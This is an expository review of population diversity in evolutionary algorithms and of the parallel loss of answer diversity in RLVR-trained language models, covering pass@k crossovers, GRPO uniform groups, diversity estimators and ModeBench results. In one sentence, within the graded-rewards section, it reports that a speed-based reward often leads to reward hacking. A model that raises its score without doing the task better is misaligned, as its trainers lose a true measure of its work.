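Using any diversity measure as a warning assumes that falling diversity means a stalled search. Gustafson tested how diversity related to success on four problems. Ant is the food-trail problem that Gregor and Spalek also used. In Parity, the program must decide whether an even number of its five inputs are 1s, for all 32 combinations. In the other two, the search must find a formula that reproduces a curve, either a fourth-degree polynomial (Quartic) or the Rastrigin function, which has many local peaks and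 dips.

Each run had 500 programs, tournaments of four and 51 generations, with crossover but no mutation. Besides distinct programs and entropy, Gustafson recorded the number of distinct fitness values, the number of distinct program shapes (judged by size and depth), and two edit distances. Both distances count the instructions that differ when two program trees are overlaid from the root down, and one gives more weight to differences near the root. To save time, he compared each program only with the best one found so far, so an unusual best program could distort the result.

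The table shows the correlation between the final population's diversity and its best fitness, over 100 runs per problem. Because Gustafson's fitness scores count errors, the signs are reversed here so that a positive correlation means more diverse populations had better solutions. With 100 runs, a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Ant | Parity | Quartic | Rastrigin |
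|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct fitness values | 0.39 | 0.78 | −0.43 | 0.06 |
| Entropy over fitness classes | 0.36 | 0.71 | −0.39 | 0.04 |
| Distinct programs | −0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Distinct shapes | −0.40 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edit distance | −0.42 | −0.32 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Edit distance, weighted to the root | −0.46 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

No measure correlated clearly with success in the same direction across all four problems. Low entropy went with worse results on Parity but better results on Quartic. The number of distinct programs, the most common measure, had little or no relation to success on any problem. On Ant, entropy and the number of distinct shapes had a correlation of −0.76, so populations with more varied scores usually had fewer distinct program shapes.

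The relationship also changed during the run. On Ant and Parity, its strength varied from generation to generation. On Quartic, it fluctuated early, and then higher entropy was increasingly associated with worse solutions. Gustafson suggests that good runs found their best program early and filled up with copies of it. If so, Rosca's alarm, which responds to flat or falling entropy, would have gone off in the runs that were doing well. On Rastrigin, most of the correlations disappeared after the early generations. Burke, Gustafson and Kendall (2004) likewise report in *Diversity in Genetic Programming* that the correlation varied between stages of the run, and that populations became similar in structure while still behaving in very different ways.

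In an earlier paper, *Advanced Population Diversity Measures in Genetic Programming* (2002), Burke, Gustafson and colleagues concluded that evolution succeeds when populations converge to a similar structure but keep a high diversity of fitness. They based this on the ant, parity and curve-fitting problems. Gustafson's later figures support this conclusion for the ant problem and partly for parity, but not for the two curve-fitting problems.

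Search could plausibly work better when programs are similar but their scores vary. Swapping branches between two unrelated programs usually ruins both, whereas similar programs are more likely to exchange parts that do comparable jobs. Varied scores help because a tournament between tied programs picks its winner at random. On Parity, the first generation had only three or four distinct scores, all near 16 errors, and later generations had between 6 and 13 distinct scores.

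But success may also affect diversity. The members of a Parity run that has reduced its errors from 16 to 4 can spread over many more error levels than those of a run stuck at 12. A run that found a good program early has also had more time to fill up with similar ones. Correlations within the final population cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Gustafson warns against reading them as causal.

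Timing is also a problem for early warning. Many runs stopped improving after 15 to 20 generations, but edit distance had generally been falling since the start, including in runs that went on to succeed. Gustafson hypothesizes that almost all runs converge on a common structure and only some converge on a good one. If so, structural convergence is too widespread to identify the runs that will stall.

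### Raising diversity on purpose

If loss of diversity causes stalling, preventing the loss should help. Gustafson tried this with a method called lineage selection. Programs that inherited their root from the same initial program form a family, and ordinarily a few families soon take over. Lineage selection fills each tournament by picking random families and then a random member of each, so a small family is as likely to be picked as a large one.

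The table compares ordinary and lineage selection after 101 generations. The regression problem is another curve-fitting task, Binomial-3.

| Problem | Weighted edit distance, ordinary | Weighted edit distance, lineage | Mean error, ordinary | Mean error, lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.6 | 2.9 | 15.1 | 10.9 |
| Parity | 1.0 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Regression | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.65 | 1.43 |

Diversity rose sharply on all three problems. Performance improved on Ant and worsened on Parity and regression, but Gustafson marks only the declines as statistically significant. Ant runs found their best programs about 20 generations later on average, which suggests they still avoided settling too early. Burke, Gustafson and colleagues (2003), in *Is increased diversity in genetic programming beneficial?*, concluded that diversity helps on Ant because the problem is deceptive. They thought diversity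 would need to be combined with elitism on Parity and regression.

Lineage selection increases diversity, but it also weakens the preference for the fittest programs, and the resulting programs were smaller. The worse results on Parity may come from weaker selection rather than from diversity itself. The experiment still shows that a large increase in diversity is not enough to improve a search.

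Some searches do better when diversity falls quickly. In particle swarm optimisation, a related method, candidates move through the search space as points instead of breeding. *Analyzing and controlling diversity in quantum-behaved particle swarm optimization* (2023) studied one variant and found that good solutions were associated with a low distance between the candidates and their average point, and that a rapid early decline in this distance was desirable. While a swarm stays scattered, it is not searching any region closely.

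### Whether diversity predicts later fitness

Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021), in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, came closer to testing prediction. They compared the number of distinct behaviours in a population with the average number of steps between two current types on the family tree. A population can have five behaviours that are all closely related because they recently branched off from one ancestor. Another may have only two, but if those separated long ago, evolution would probably have trouble recreating one from the other.

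For each run they calculated the transfer entropy from diversity to fitness, which is the information that diversity at one time gives about fitness k generations later, beyond what fitness at the earlier time gives. This measure suits early warning because a signal is only useful if it adds information to the scores the engineer already has.

The main test problem rewards an algorithm for exploring many paths at once. Each selection method ran 50 times, for 500,000 generations. With the three methods designed to maintain diversity, ancestry predicted later fitness substantially better than the number of behaviours did, even tens of thousands of generations ahead. Both measures predicted much less on four other problems, including one based on evolving sorting procedures and one on simple programming exercises, but ancestry still did better where there was a visible difference.

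Hernandez and colleagues call this strong evidence that ancestry is generally the better predictor. That seems fair as a comparison between the two measures, but it doesn't show that ancestry would work as an early warning. Transfer entropy is never negative, so it shows that diversity carries information but not whether high diversity is a good or bad sign. Among individual runs that used the same selection method, Hernandez and colleagues found no consistent correlation between ancestral diversity and fitness. One method lost ancestral diversity as it approached a good solution, which gave a negative correlation. For another, a strong positive correlation in the pilot runs disappeared when they repeated the experiment.

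The correlation was missing among runs of the same selection method, which is where an engineer would usually need it to identify runs in trouble. The pattern was clearer between methods. Excluding purely random selection, methods that kept more ancestral diversity tended to finish with better solutions on the exploration problem. Ancestry may therefore be more useful for choosing an algorithm than for monitoring it. The researchers also mention, as an anecdote, that ancestry in the first few generations helped them check whether they had set up two of the methods correctly.

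### Diversity that crossover can use

One explanation for these mixed results is that diversity only helps if the algorithm's operators can use it to produce better solutions. Bhattacharya gives the example of two parents near different peaks. If crossover blends their values, the offspring lands between the peaks, where fitness may be low. A diverse population can therefore waste evaluations on poor offspring.

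Cerf and Lengler (2024) made the point precisely for two test problems in *How Population Diversity Influences the Efficiency of Crossover*. Their algorithm keeps a population of N strings of L bits, creates one offspring at a time and discards one of the worst members. It uses uniform crossover, which takes each bit from either parent with equal probability.

On OneMax, crossover needs very little diversity to produce a fitter offspring. If two equally fit parents differ in two positions, each has a 1 where the other has a 0. An offspring inherits both 1s with probability 1/4, and is then fitter than either parent.

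The other problem, LeadingOnes, counts only the 1s before the first 0, so 110111 scores 2. To improve this string, the algorithm must change the third bit, and differences elsewhere in a crossover partner don't help. With mutation alone, at an average of one flipped bit per offspring, the algorithm needs about 0.86L² evaluations. It would need about twice as many if each improvement raised the score by only 1, but the bit after a newly gained 1 is often already a 1, so the score often rises by more.

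Crossover could provide more of these free steps. Suppose one member has just gained a 1 at position k + 1 but has a 0 at position k + 2, while an older member has the reverse. Crossover between them can combine the two 1s. But in a typical population, hardly any older members differ from the newer one at exactly the right position. Each time one member reaches a new level, its descendants replace all the other members, and most of the diversity is lost.

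Cerf and Lengler proved that the average Hamming distance in a population of N strings stays at most proportional to N. The chance that any member has the required bit is then at most on the order of N²/L, where L is the string length. For 10 strings of 10,000 bits, that bound is roughly 1%, ignoring a constant factor. Crossover therefore gives no substantial speed-up for any population somewhat smaller than the square root of L.

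A small change to the algorithm removed the obstacle by making it keep whichever of two equally fit members makes the population more diverse. Even in a population of two, the distance between members then grows in proportion to L, and the search becomes faster by a constant factor. An average distance of 2 is therefore ample on OneMax but almost useless on LeadingOnes, so no single threshold for low diversity could suit both.

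A third problem, Jump, shows that a search can look stuck when it is about to succeed. Fitness rises with the number of 1s until only k zeros are left. Strings with fewer zeros score badly, except for the optimum, which has none. The population gathers on the plateau of strings with exactly k zeros, which all have the same fitness. The fitness gap and the entropy over fitness classes are then both zero, and can stay there for a long time.

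An algorithm using only mutation must flip all k zeros at once, which takes on the order of L^k evaluations, or about a million for k = 3 and L = 100. In *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds on Jump_k*, Lengler, Opris and Sudholt (2024) proved that crossover does far better because the population on the plateau becomes almost as diverse as possible. As Cerf and Lengler describe the result, two typical members differ in 2k positions, so they have no zeros in common. Uniform crossover then picks the 1 at all 2k positions with probability (1/2)^(2k), or 1 in 4^k, which is 1 in 64 for k = 3.

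The proof covers a modified algorithm in which each pair of parents produces several offspring and only the fittest goes forward, so it does not establish the same speed for the standard version. In this modified algorithm, the Hamming distance reflects progress that doesn't show in the fitness scores, because it rises while fitness stays constant and that rise makes the jump possible. Without crossover, the same distances would not help, because each member would still have to flip its own k zeros.

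## The gap between one sample and the best of many

The fitness gap has a direct counterpart in repeated sampling when an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and someone draws g independent answers, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected average score is p. The best score is 1 unless all g answers are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^g. The expected gap between best and average is therefore

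1 − (1 − p)^g − p.

The first part, 1 − (1 − p)^g, is pass@g, the probability that at least one of g sampled answers is correct. With a single answer this is just p, or pass@1, so the gap equals pass@g minus pass@1. For eight answers it comes to:

| Success rate p | pass@8 | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.149 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.496 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The gap is widest, at 0.65, when the success rate is about 0.26, and it shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0 or 1. A small gap can therefore mean that the model nearly always fails or that it nearly always succeeds. The fitness gap was ambiguous in the same way, but here pass@1 resolves the ambiguity because the highest possible score is known to be 1.

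For a single question, the gap depends only on p, the probability that one sample is correct, so eight copies of one correct answer score the same as eight different correct answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had near-perfect pass@8 on five kinds of task, although its correct answers were less varied than those of much weaker models.

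### Averaging over questions

Benchmarks report averages over many questions, and two models with the same average accuracy can have very different gaps. A model that always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%, so its gap is zero. A model that solves every question half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%.

Over a set of questions, the gap also depends on how evenly the successes are spread across the questions, which average accuracy doesn't show. For a given average, the gap is largest when all questions are equally hard for the model. Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and the true gap is usually smaller.

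The gap can also narrow because the model's single answers improve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On a test set of 500 problems, a common form of RLVR raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. The gap therefore shrank from 31.7 points to 15.5. Better single answers accounted for 13 of those 16.2 points, and questions the model no longer solved in 256 attempts accounted for 3.2. Pass@k itself is therefore a better measure of lost abilities than its distance from pass@1.

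### The crossover at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for a range of models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR-trained models beat their base models with one answer per question, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 answers per question.

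The distribution of accuracy across questions explains how both results can be true. After RLVR, a smaller model had more Minerva questions that it solved almost every time, fewer that it solved 10% or 20% of the time, and more that it never solved. Raising one question's success rate from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 0.7 to its pass@1, while a fall from 0.02 to zero subtracts only 0.02. At k = 256, the first change adds almost nothing to pass@k, because the model was already almost certain to succeed at least once, while the second subtracts 0.99.

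Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on questions it could already solve, without giving it new ways of reasoning. A base model might reach the right answer by luck when it has hundreds of attempts, so they read each model's solutions to the hardest questions it had solved in a set of school problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's, but it still fell behind at large k.

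Chen and colleagues reproduced the crossover and found that much of the damage came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang applied a stricter test, which required statistical evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Of nine public RLVR models sampled under ordinary length limits, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. It was one of four of these models that Yue and colleagues had also used, and the curves of all four had appeared to cross.

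However, many of these tests were too weak to detect a small crossover. In a simulation based on one of the models, a test with 1,000 questions and 256 answers per question detected that model's later deficit only 21% of the time.

The length limit also matters, because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model had 31% of its answers cut off, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR, a model trained from it. The two models' curves didn't cross at that limit. On the same questions, they crossed at limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only the crossing at 32,000 had statistical support.

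Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems at the longest limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their bases as the number of answers grew. DeepScaleR, for example, went from 7.6 points ahead of its base with one answer to 2.0 points behind with 128. The two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant deficit. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four models with RLVR from one base and drew up to 4,096 answers per question. All four fell behind the base at around 200 answers and finished 10 to 17 problems behind out of 3,000, although only one met the strict criterion. A model trained with SFT instead stayed ahead throughout.

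The crossover therefore seems to be real in some models, but it is often small and it is not a general law of RLVR.

### Which questions are lost and gained

In the DeepScaleR comparison, the base model solved 33 problems at least once that the trained model never solved. By Yang's figures, the trained model solved about 12 that the base model never did. These few dozen problems account for the trained model's whole deficit at k = 128. Difficulty alone doesn't determine which problems a model loses. The base model solved two problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. ProRL, another model trained with RLVR, solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the lost problems, the trained models mostly repeated a single wrong answer.

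Chen and colleagues dispute the inference that RLVR adds no abilities. During training, their model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. A fall in total pass@256 can therefore hide gains on individual problems. But 256 failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach, either before or after training, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

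*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how training on solvable problems could help a model solve harder ones. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, and most batches of 100 attempts contain no success. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds in 35% of attempts without having learned any new kind of step.

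Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved when a crossover must occur in a simplified model of training. The language model chooses from the same set of strategies for every question, and each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each question. Training multiplies each strategy's probability of being chosen by a factor that grows exponentially with its average success, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This has the same form as the takeover of a population under fitness-proportionate selection.

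For example, strategy A might solve 80% of the questions and strategy B might solve only the other 20%. If the model starts by using A 90% of the time and B the rest, pass@1 is 74% and pass@256 is almost 100%. By the time training has cut B's share to 0.03%, pass@1 has risen to 80% but pass@256 has fallen to 81%.

Suppose each strategy can solve some questions that no other strategy can. Then any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one question. If it is also true that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest questions, a crossover is certain. If a successful strategy can solve those questions too, there may be no crossover, which could explain why Yang found one in some models but not others.

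Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. This conclusion depends on training changing only how often the model uses each strategy. If training also makes the individual steps more reliable, the strategies improve and the theorem no longer applies.

### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

The gap also affects training directly in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer against the others:

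advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four are correct, each correct answer gets 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the formula divides zero by zero, as Srinivas and Patnaik's final rule does in a uniform population. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the rewards for that question don't change the model.

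How much the rewards in a group vary can be calculated from p. If a share r of the answers is correct, the variance of their rewards is r(1 − r), or r − r². The expected value of r is p, and the expected value of r² is p² + p(1 − p)/g, because r itself varies from group to group. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected variance:

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, derived this formula, along with the probability that all g rewards are the same, which is p^g + (1 − p)^g. For groups of eight, the two formulas give:

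| Success rate p | Expected variance | Groups with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.017 | 85% |
| 0.083 | 0.067 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 43% |

Most groups are uniform when p is below the lower solution of p^g + (1 − p)^g = 1/2 or, by symmetry, above the upper one. For g = 8, p⁸ is negligible at the lower solution, so (1 − p)⁸ ≈ 1/2, which gives thresholds of about 0.083 and 0.917. Larger groups narrow the ranges where most groups are uniform, but slowly. The lower threshold is 0.159 for groups of 4, 0.042 for groups of 16 and 0.021 for groups of 32.

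These formulas apply to one question at a time. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, all of its groups are uniform, but applying the formulas to its average accuracy of 50% gives a share of less than 1%. Using the average never overestimates the share of uniform groups, because uneven success rates can only increase it. An average below 0.083 therefore means that most groups of eight are uniform, but most can also be uniform when the average is higher. Aphale and Liu apply the threshold to average accuracy in their training experiment, so their estimates of the share of uniform groups are minimums.

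### How a vanished gap causes stalling

An evolutionary algorithm can still progress when its candidates have equal fitness, because crossover can combine different candidates, as it does on the plateau of the Jump problem. GRPO has no such mechanism. Eight different wrong answers produce the same zero advantages as eight copies of one wrong answer. A zero gap is therefore both a sign and a cause of stalling.

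The lack of a signal does little harm on a question the model has mastered, but it can do more on one the model rarely solves. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that at a success rate of 1%, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time. If that rate stayed constant, the first correct answer would appear after about 13 groups on average. Meanwhile, training on other questions changes the shared weights, which can make the rare solution even rarer. The base model would solve such a question at least once in 92% of batches of 256, so the loss of that solution shows up at large k.

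Zhou tested this account by changing how GRPO treats risky questions. When eight answers from the base model included no correct one, training on that question only kept the model close to the base model's behaviour. Over three training runs, this gave higher pass@1 and higher success at large k than ordinary GRPO.

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that instead discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until every question in the batch has both right and wrong answers. The score on a mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50% when the developers added this step, but they added it last, after several other changes, so its separate effect is uncertain. The step also doesn't help with questions whose answers are all wrong, because the system skips them.

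*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions with only wrong answers and a model's relative performance. This is weak evidence of stalling, because a model that fails more questions would likely perform worse anyway.

In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on questions that ordinary GRPO ignores because all eight sampled answers were wrong. Each wrong answer received a reward of −1 regardless of the others, so training made those answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on harder benchmarks. The stall therefore comes from scoring answers against their group, not from RLVR in general.

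### Graded rewards

GRPO also works with graded rewards, such as quality scores from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate answers. Exact ties are then rare, so most groups produce some signal. But if four answers score 0.50 and four score 0.51, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and 1, the same as for four wrong and four right answers. A trivial difference, or an error by the reward model, can have as much influence as a real difference in quality.

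*LightningRL* (2026) describes a reward that combines correctness with speed. When every answer in a group is wrong, only speed distinguishes them, which often leads to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. Not dividing by the standard deviation would keep small differences small. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this also reduces the weight of questions with only a few correct answers, which may be especially valuable for learning.

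The gap also reflects errors in the reward model. Suppose the true quality of the answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The best score among eight answers is then expected to exceed the average by about 2.0, but the answer with that score is expected to be only about 1.0 better in true quality. If all eight answers were equally good, the expected gap would still be about 1.4, all of it due to error. Eight paraphrases of one story could therefore produce a wide gap if the reward model's scores vary with wording.

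## Counting distinct answers in repeated samples

Pass@k doesn't show whether a model's correct answers differ from one another. Detecting mode collapse requires sorting the samples into solution modes (classes of outputs that count as the same answer) and measuring how the samples are spread across them.

### Three measures of one batch

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and the outputs fall into four modes, with 10, 3, 2 and 1 samples. The simplest measure is the number of distinct answers, which is 4. It gives the answer that came up once as much weight as the one that came up ten times.

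An effective number also takes the shares into account. It is the number of equally common answers that would give the same diversity score as the observed mixture. One possible score is the Shannon entropy that Rosca applied to fitness classes, with pₖ now standing for the share of samples in mode k:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = 0.294 + 0.314 + 0.260 + 0.173 = 1.041

A mixture of m equally common answers has an entropy of ln m, so the effective number is e^1.041, or about 2.8.

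Another score is the chance that two samples give the same answer. It is the sum of the squared shares, (100 + 9 + 4 + 1)/256 = 0.445. If m answers were equally common, this chance would be 1/m, so the effective number of answers is 1/0.445, or about 2.2.

The three measures differ in how much weight they give to rare answers:

| Samples per answer | Distinct answers | Effective number, entropy | Effective number, pairwise |
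|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Splitting the six minority samples into six separate answers raises the distinct count by 75%, the entropy-based number by 34% and the pairwise number by only 8%. The pairwise number squares each answer's share, so an answer with a share of 1/16 adds only 1/256 to the chance of a repeat. It therefore shows well when one answer dominates, but it would hardly change if the model stopped giving its rare answers.

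The shares give an estimated chance of 1 − 0.445 = 0.555 that two samples differ. This "plug-in" estimate is slightly too low on average because it includes the 16 pairings of a sample with itself, which always match. Of the 120 pairs of separate samples, 45 + 3 + 1 = 49 match, so the unbiased estimate is 71/120, or 0.592. This equals the plug-in estimate multiplied by N/(N − 1), the same factor as in the shortcut for the mean Hamming distance.

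### Batch size and accuracy

If the shares above were the model's true probabilities, a batch of 4 samples would contain 2.2 distinct answers on average, a batch of 16 would contain 3.5, and a batch of 64 would contain 4.0. The unbiased estimate of the chance that two samples differ would average 0.555 at every batch size. Species counts in ecology also depend on sample size. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* reports that sample size has a strong effect on the number of species, a moderate effect on entropy-based diversity, and a weak effect on pairwise diversity.

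McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed the problem with entropy for language models. They grouped answers by meaning and found that the plug-in estimate from about 10 samples was on average lower than a reference based on 100 samples. They wanted to detect wrong answers to factual questions, where a wide spread of answers is a bad sign because it suggests the model is guessing.

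Accuracy also affects the count if only correct answers qualify. Suppose a sample is correct with probability P, and a share q of the correct answers belongs to a given mode. That mode is missing from all K samples with probability (1 − Pq)^K, so the expected number of distinct correct answers is

Σ [1 − (1 − Pq)^K],

summed over the modes. This number can rise while the mixture narrows, as in this example with four modes:

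| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy P | 20% | 90% |
| Shares q of the correct answers | 25% each | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Expected distinct correct answers in 8 samples | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Chance that two correct answers differ | 0.75 | 0.27 |

d'Aliberti and colleagues prefer the measure in the last row for this reason, since it does not depend on accuracy. But the example also shows a weakness of that measure. The three less common answers each had a 5% chance of appearing in a given sample before training and have a 4.5% chance afterwards, so the model has lost almost nothing. Training mainly replaced wrong answers with copies of one right answer, and a user who draws eight samples now sees more variety than before.

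Subtracting pass@8 from the distinct count helps distinguish this case from a real loss. The difference is the expected number of distinct correct answers beyond the first, which rises from 0.51 to 0.92 in the example. If the difference falls as well, users are getting fewer alternatives.

### Estimating the answers that have not appeared

Ecologists compare samples of different sizes by rarefaction, which calculates how many species a smaller sample would have contained on average. If an answer appears in n of the N samples, a random subset of k misses it with probability C(N − n, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the batch of 16, a subset of 8 would contain 1 + 0.9 + 0.77 + 0.5 = 3.2 distinct answers on average. Another batch of 8 with three distinct answers is therefore about as varied as the batch of 16 with four. Rarefaction doesn't show how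 many distinct answers a larger batch would contain.

The Good–Turing estimate addresses that question. Alan Turing devised it while working on the Enigma code, and Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). It estimates the chance that the next sample is a new answer as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of answers seen exactly once and n is the number of samples. For the batch above, this is 1/16, or about 6%, so the answers already seen cover an estimated 94% of the model's output. For the batch with six singletons, it is 6/16, or about 38%.

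*On species richness and rarefaction* shows how the expected number of singletons, answers that appear exactly once, relates to the chance that the last draw gives a new answer. An answer with probability p first appears on the nth draw with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1), because it must be missing from the first n − 1 draws. It is n times as likely to appear exactly once in n draws, because its single appearance could be on any of them. Summing over all answers shows that the expected number of singletons is n times the probability that the nth draw gives a new answer.

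McCabe and colleagues used this coverage to correct the entropy. The standard correction scales down the observed shares to leave room for unseen answers, then gives extra weight to answers that a small batch could easily miss. For the batch of 16, it raises the effective number from 2.8 to about 3.3. Their own variant more than halved the mean squared error of the entropy estimate for all five models they tested on a set of biomedical questions.

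They also estimated the total number of answers by dividing the number seen by the coverage, which gives 4/0.9375, or about 4.3. This step is less reliable because coverage is a share of the probability, and the remaining 6% could belong to one unseen answer or to a hundred very rare ones.

These methods assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which repeated sampling provides as long as the weights, prompt and temperature stay the same. They also need a reliable rule for what counts as the same answer. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that treating paraphrases as separate answers inflates the number of singletons. If the three samples of the second answer were worded differently and counted as separate answers, the estimated chance of a new answer would rise from 6% to 25%.

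A batch of 16 is also very small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error of the Good–Turing estimate that holds for any distribution. At 95% confidence and 16 samples, the bound is ±1.33, which is useless because a probability can only range from 0 to 1. Reducing it to ±0.1 takes about 2,600 samples. The actual error is usually smaller than this worst case, but the batch can't guarantee that.

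Extrapolating far beyond the sample is riskier still. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) queried language models 30,000 times, asking for 20 mathematical theorems each time, and used a smoothed Good–Turing estimate to predict how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. GPT-3.5 had named 868 valid theorems and GPT-4o 702, but the estimates reversed their order, with totals of 1,064 and 1,189. Researchers who study microbial diversity advise extrapolating a species count to at most two or three times the sample size. The 20 theorems in one list are also not independent draws, because a model usually avoids repeating itself within a list.

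### ModeBench

Free text rarely comes with a clear rule for what counts as the same answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoided this problem by building ModeBench, a benchmark in which the program that checks an answer also identifies its solution mode. It covers five kinds of task:

| Domain | Task | What defines a mode | Average known modes per question, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Finish colouring a network so that linked points differ | The colours chosen | 6.3 |
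| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation, ignoring the order within a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The four divisors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The sequence of intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

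In one Countdown question, the numbers 3, 6 and 9 must make 18. Both 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 / 3 are correct, and they count as different modes. Each domain has five difficulty levels, with 384 training questions and 128 test questions per level.

The main measure is pairwise correct-mode diversity,

PCMD = 1 − Σ q²,

which is the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes. It is 0 if every correct answer is the same and 0.75 if four modes are equally common. The researchers estimate it from pairs of separate samples and average it over the questions with at least two correct answers.

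They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on each domain with three RLVR methods and repeated each combination five times. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest drop was in Python, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test questions in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

Higher accuracy alone does not explain the fall. In eight samples, the average number of correct modes beyond the first dropped by 98–99% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 42–72% in two larger models. All three models therefore produced fewer correct alternatives, unlike the model in the worked example.

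Training could also distort the comparison by changing which questions have two correct answers from the model and so qualify for the average. The researchers checked this with 64 new samples per question in Graph and PantryPlan, using only questions that qualified both before and after training. PCMD was lower after Dr. GRPO training in all 30 runs, across all three models and both domains.

The size of some ModeBench results depends on the definition of a mode. The replay method described below added 0.43 distinct answers per eight samples in Python at the second difficulty level. When the researchers counted the two divisors in a pair, such as 3 and 6 for 18, as one answer, the gain fell to 0.08.

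### Accurate models with few answers

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven frontier models, which they did not train. On the first three difficulty levels, these models answered about 99% of questions correctly but had an average PCMD of only 0.23. The most diverse of the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters reached 0.57, although it answered only 27% of its questions. The frontier models' effective number of modes ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

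All 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the Graph questions at the third level were correct. But eight answers to the same question contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average, and 95% of pairs of answers to the same question were identical. If the model had used all the valid colourings equally often, about 19% of pairs would have been identical.

To see whether the missing answers would turn up with more sampling, the researchers drew 512 samples from this model for each of 480 questions. Most of the curves of modes found against samples drawn flattened early. In Python, the model found an average of 3.8, 1.4 and 1.3 modes at the three levels, out of roughly 222, 336 and 355. On MathIR, it found about two of at least five modes at the first level and only one at the others. PantryPlan was an exception. The model found 5 to 7 of about 17 modes there, and the last doubling of the sample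 still added 0.6 or 0.7.

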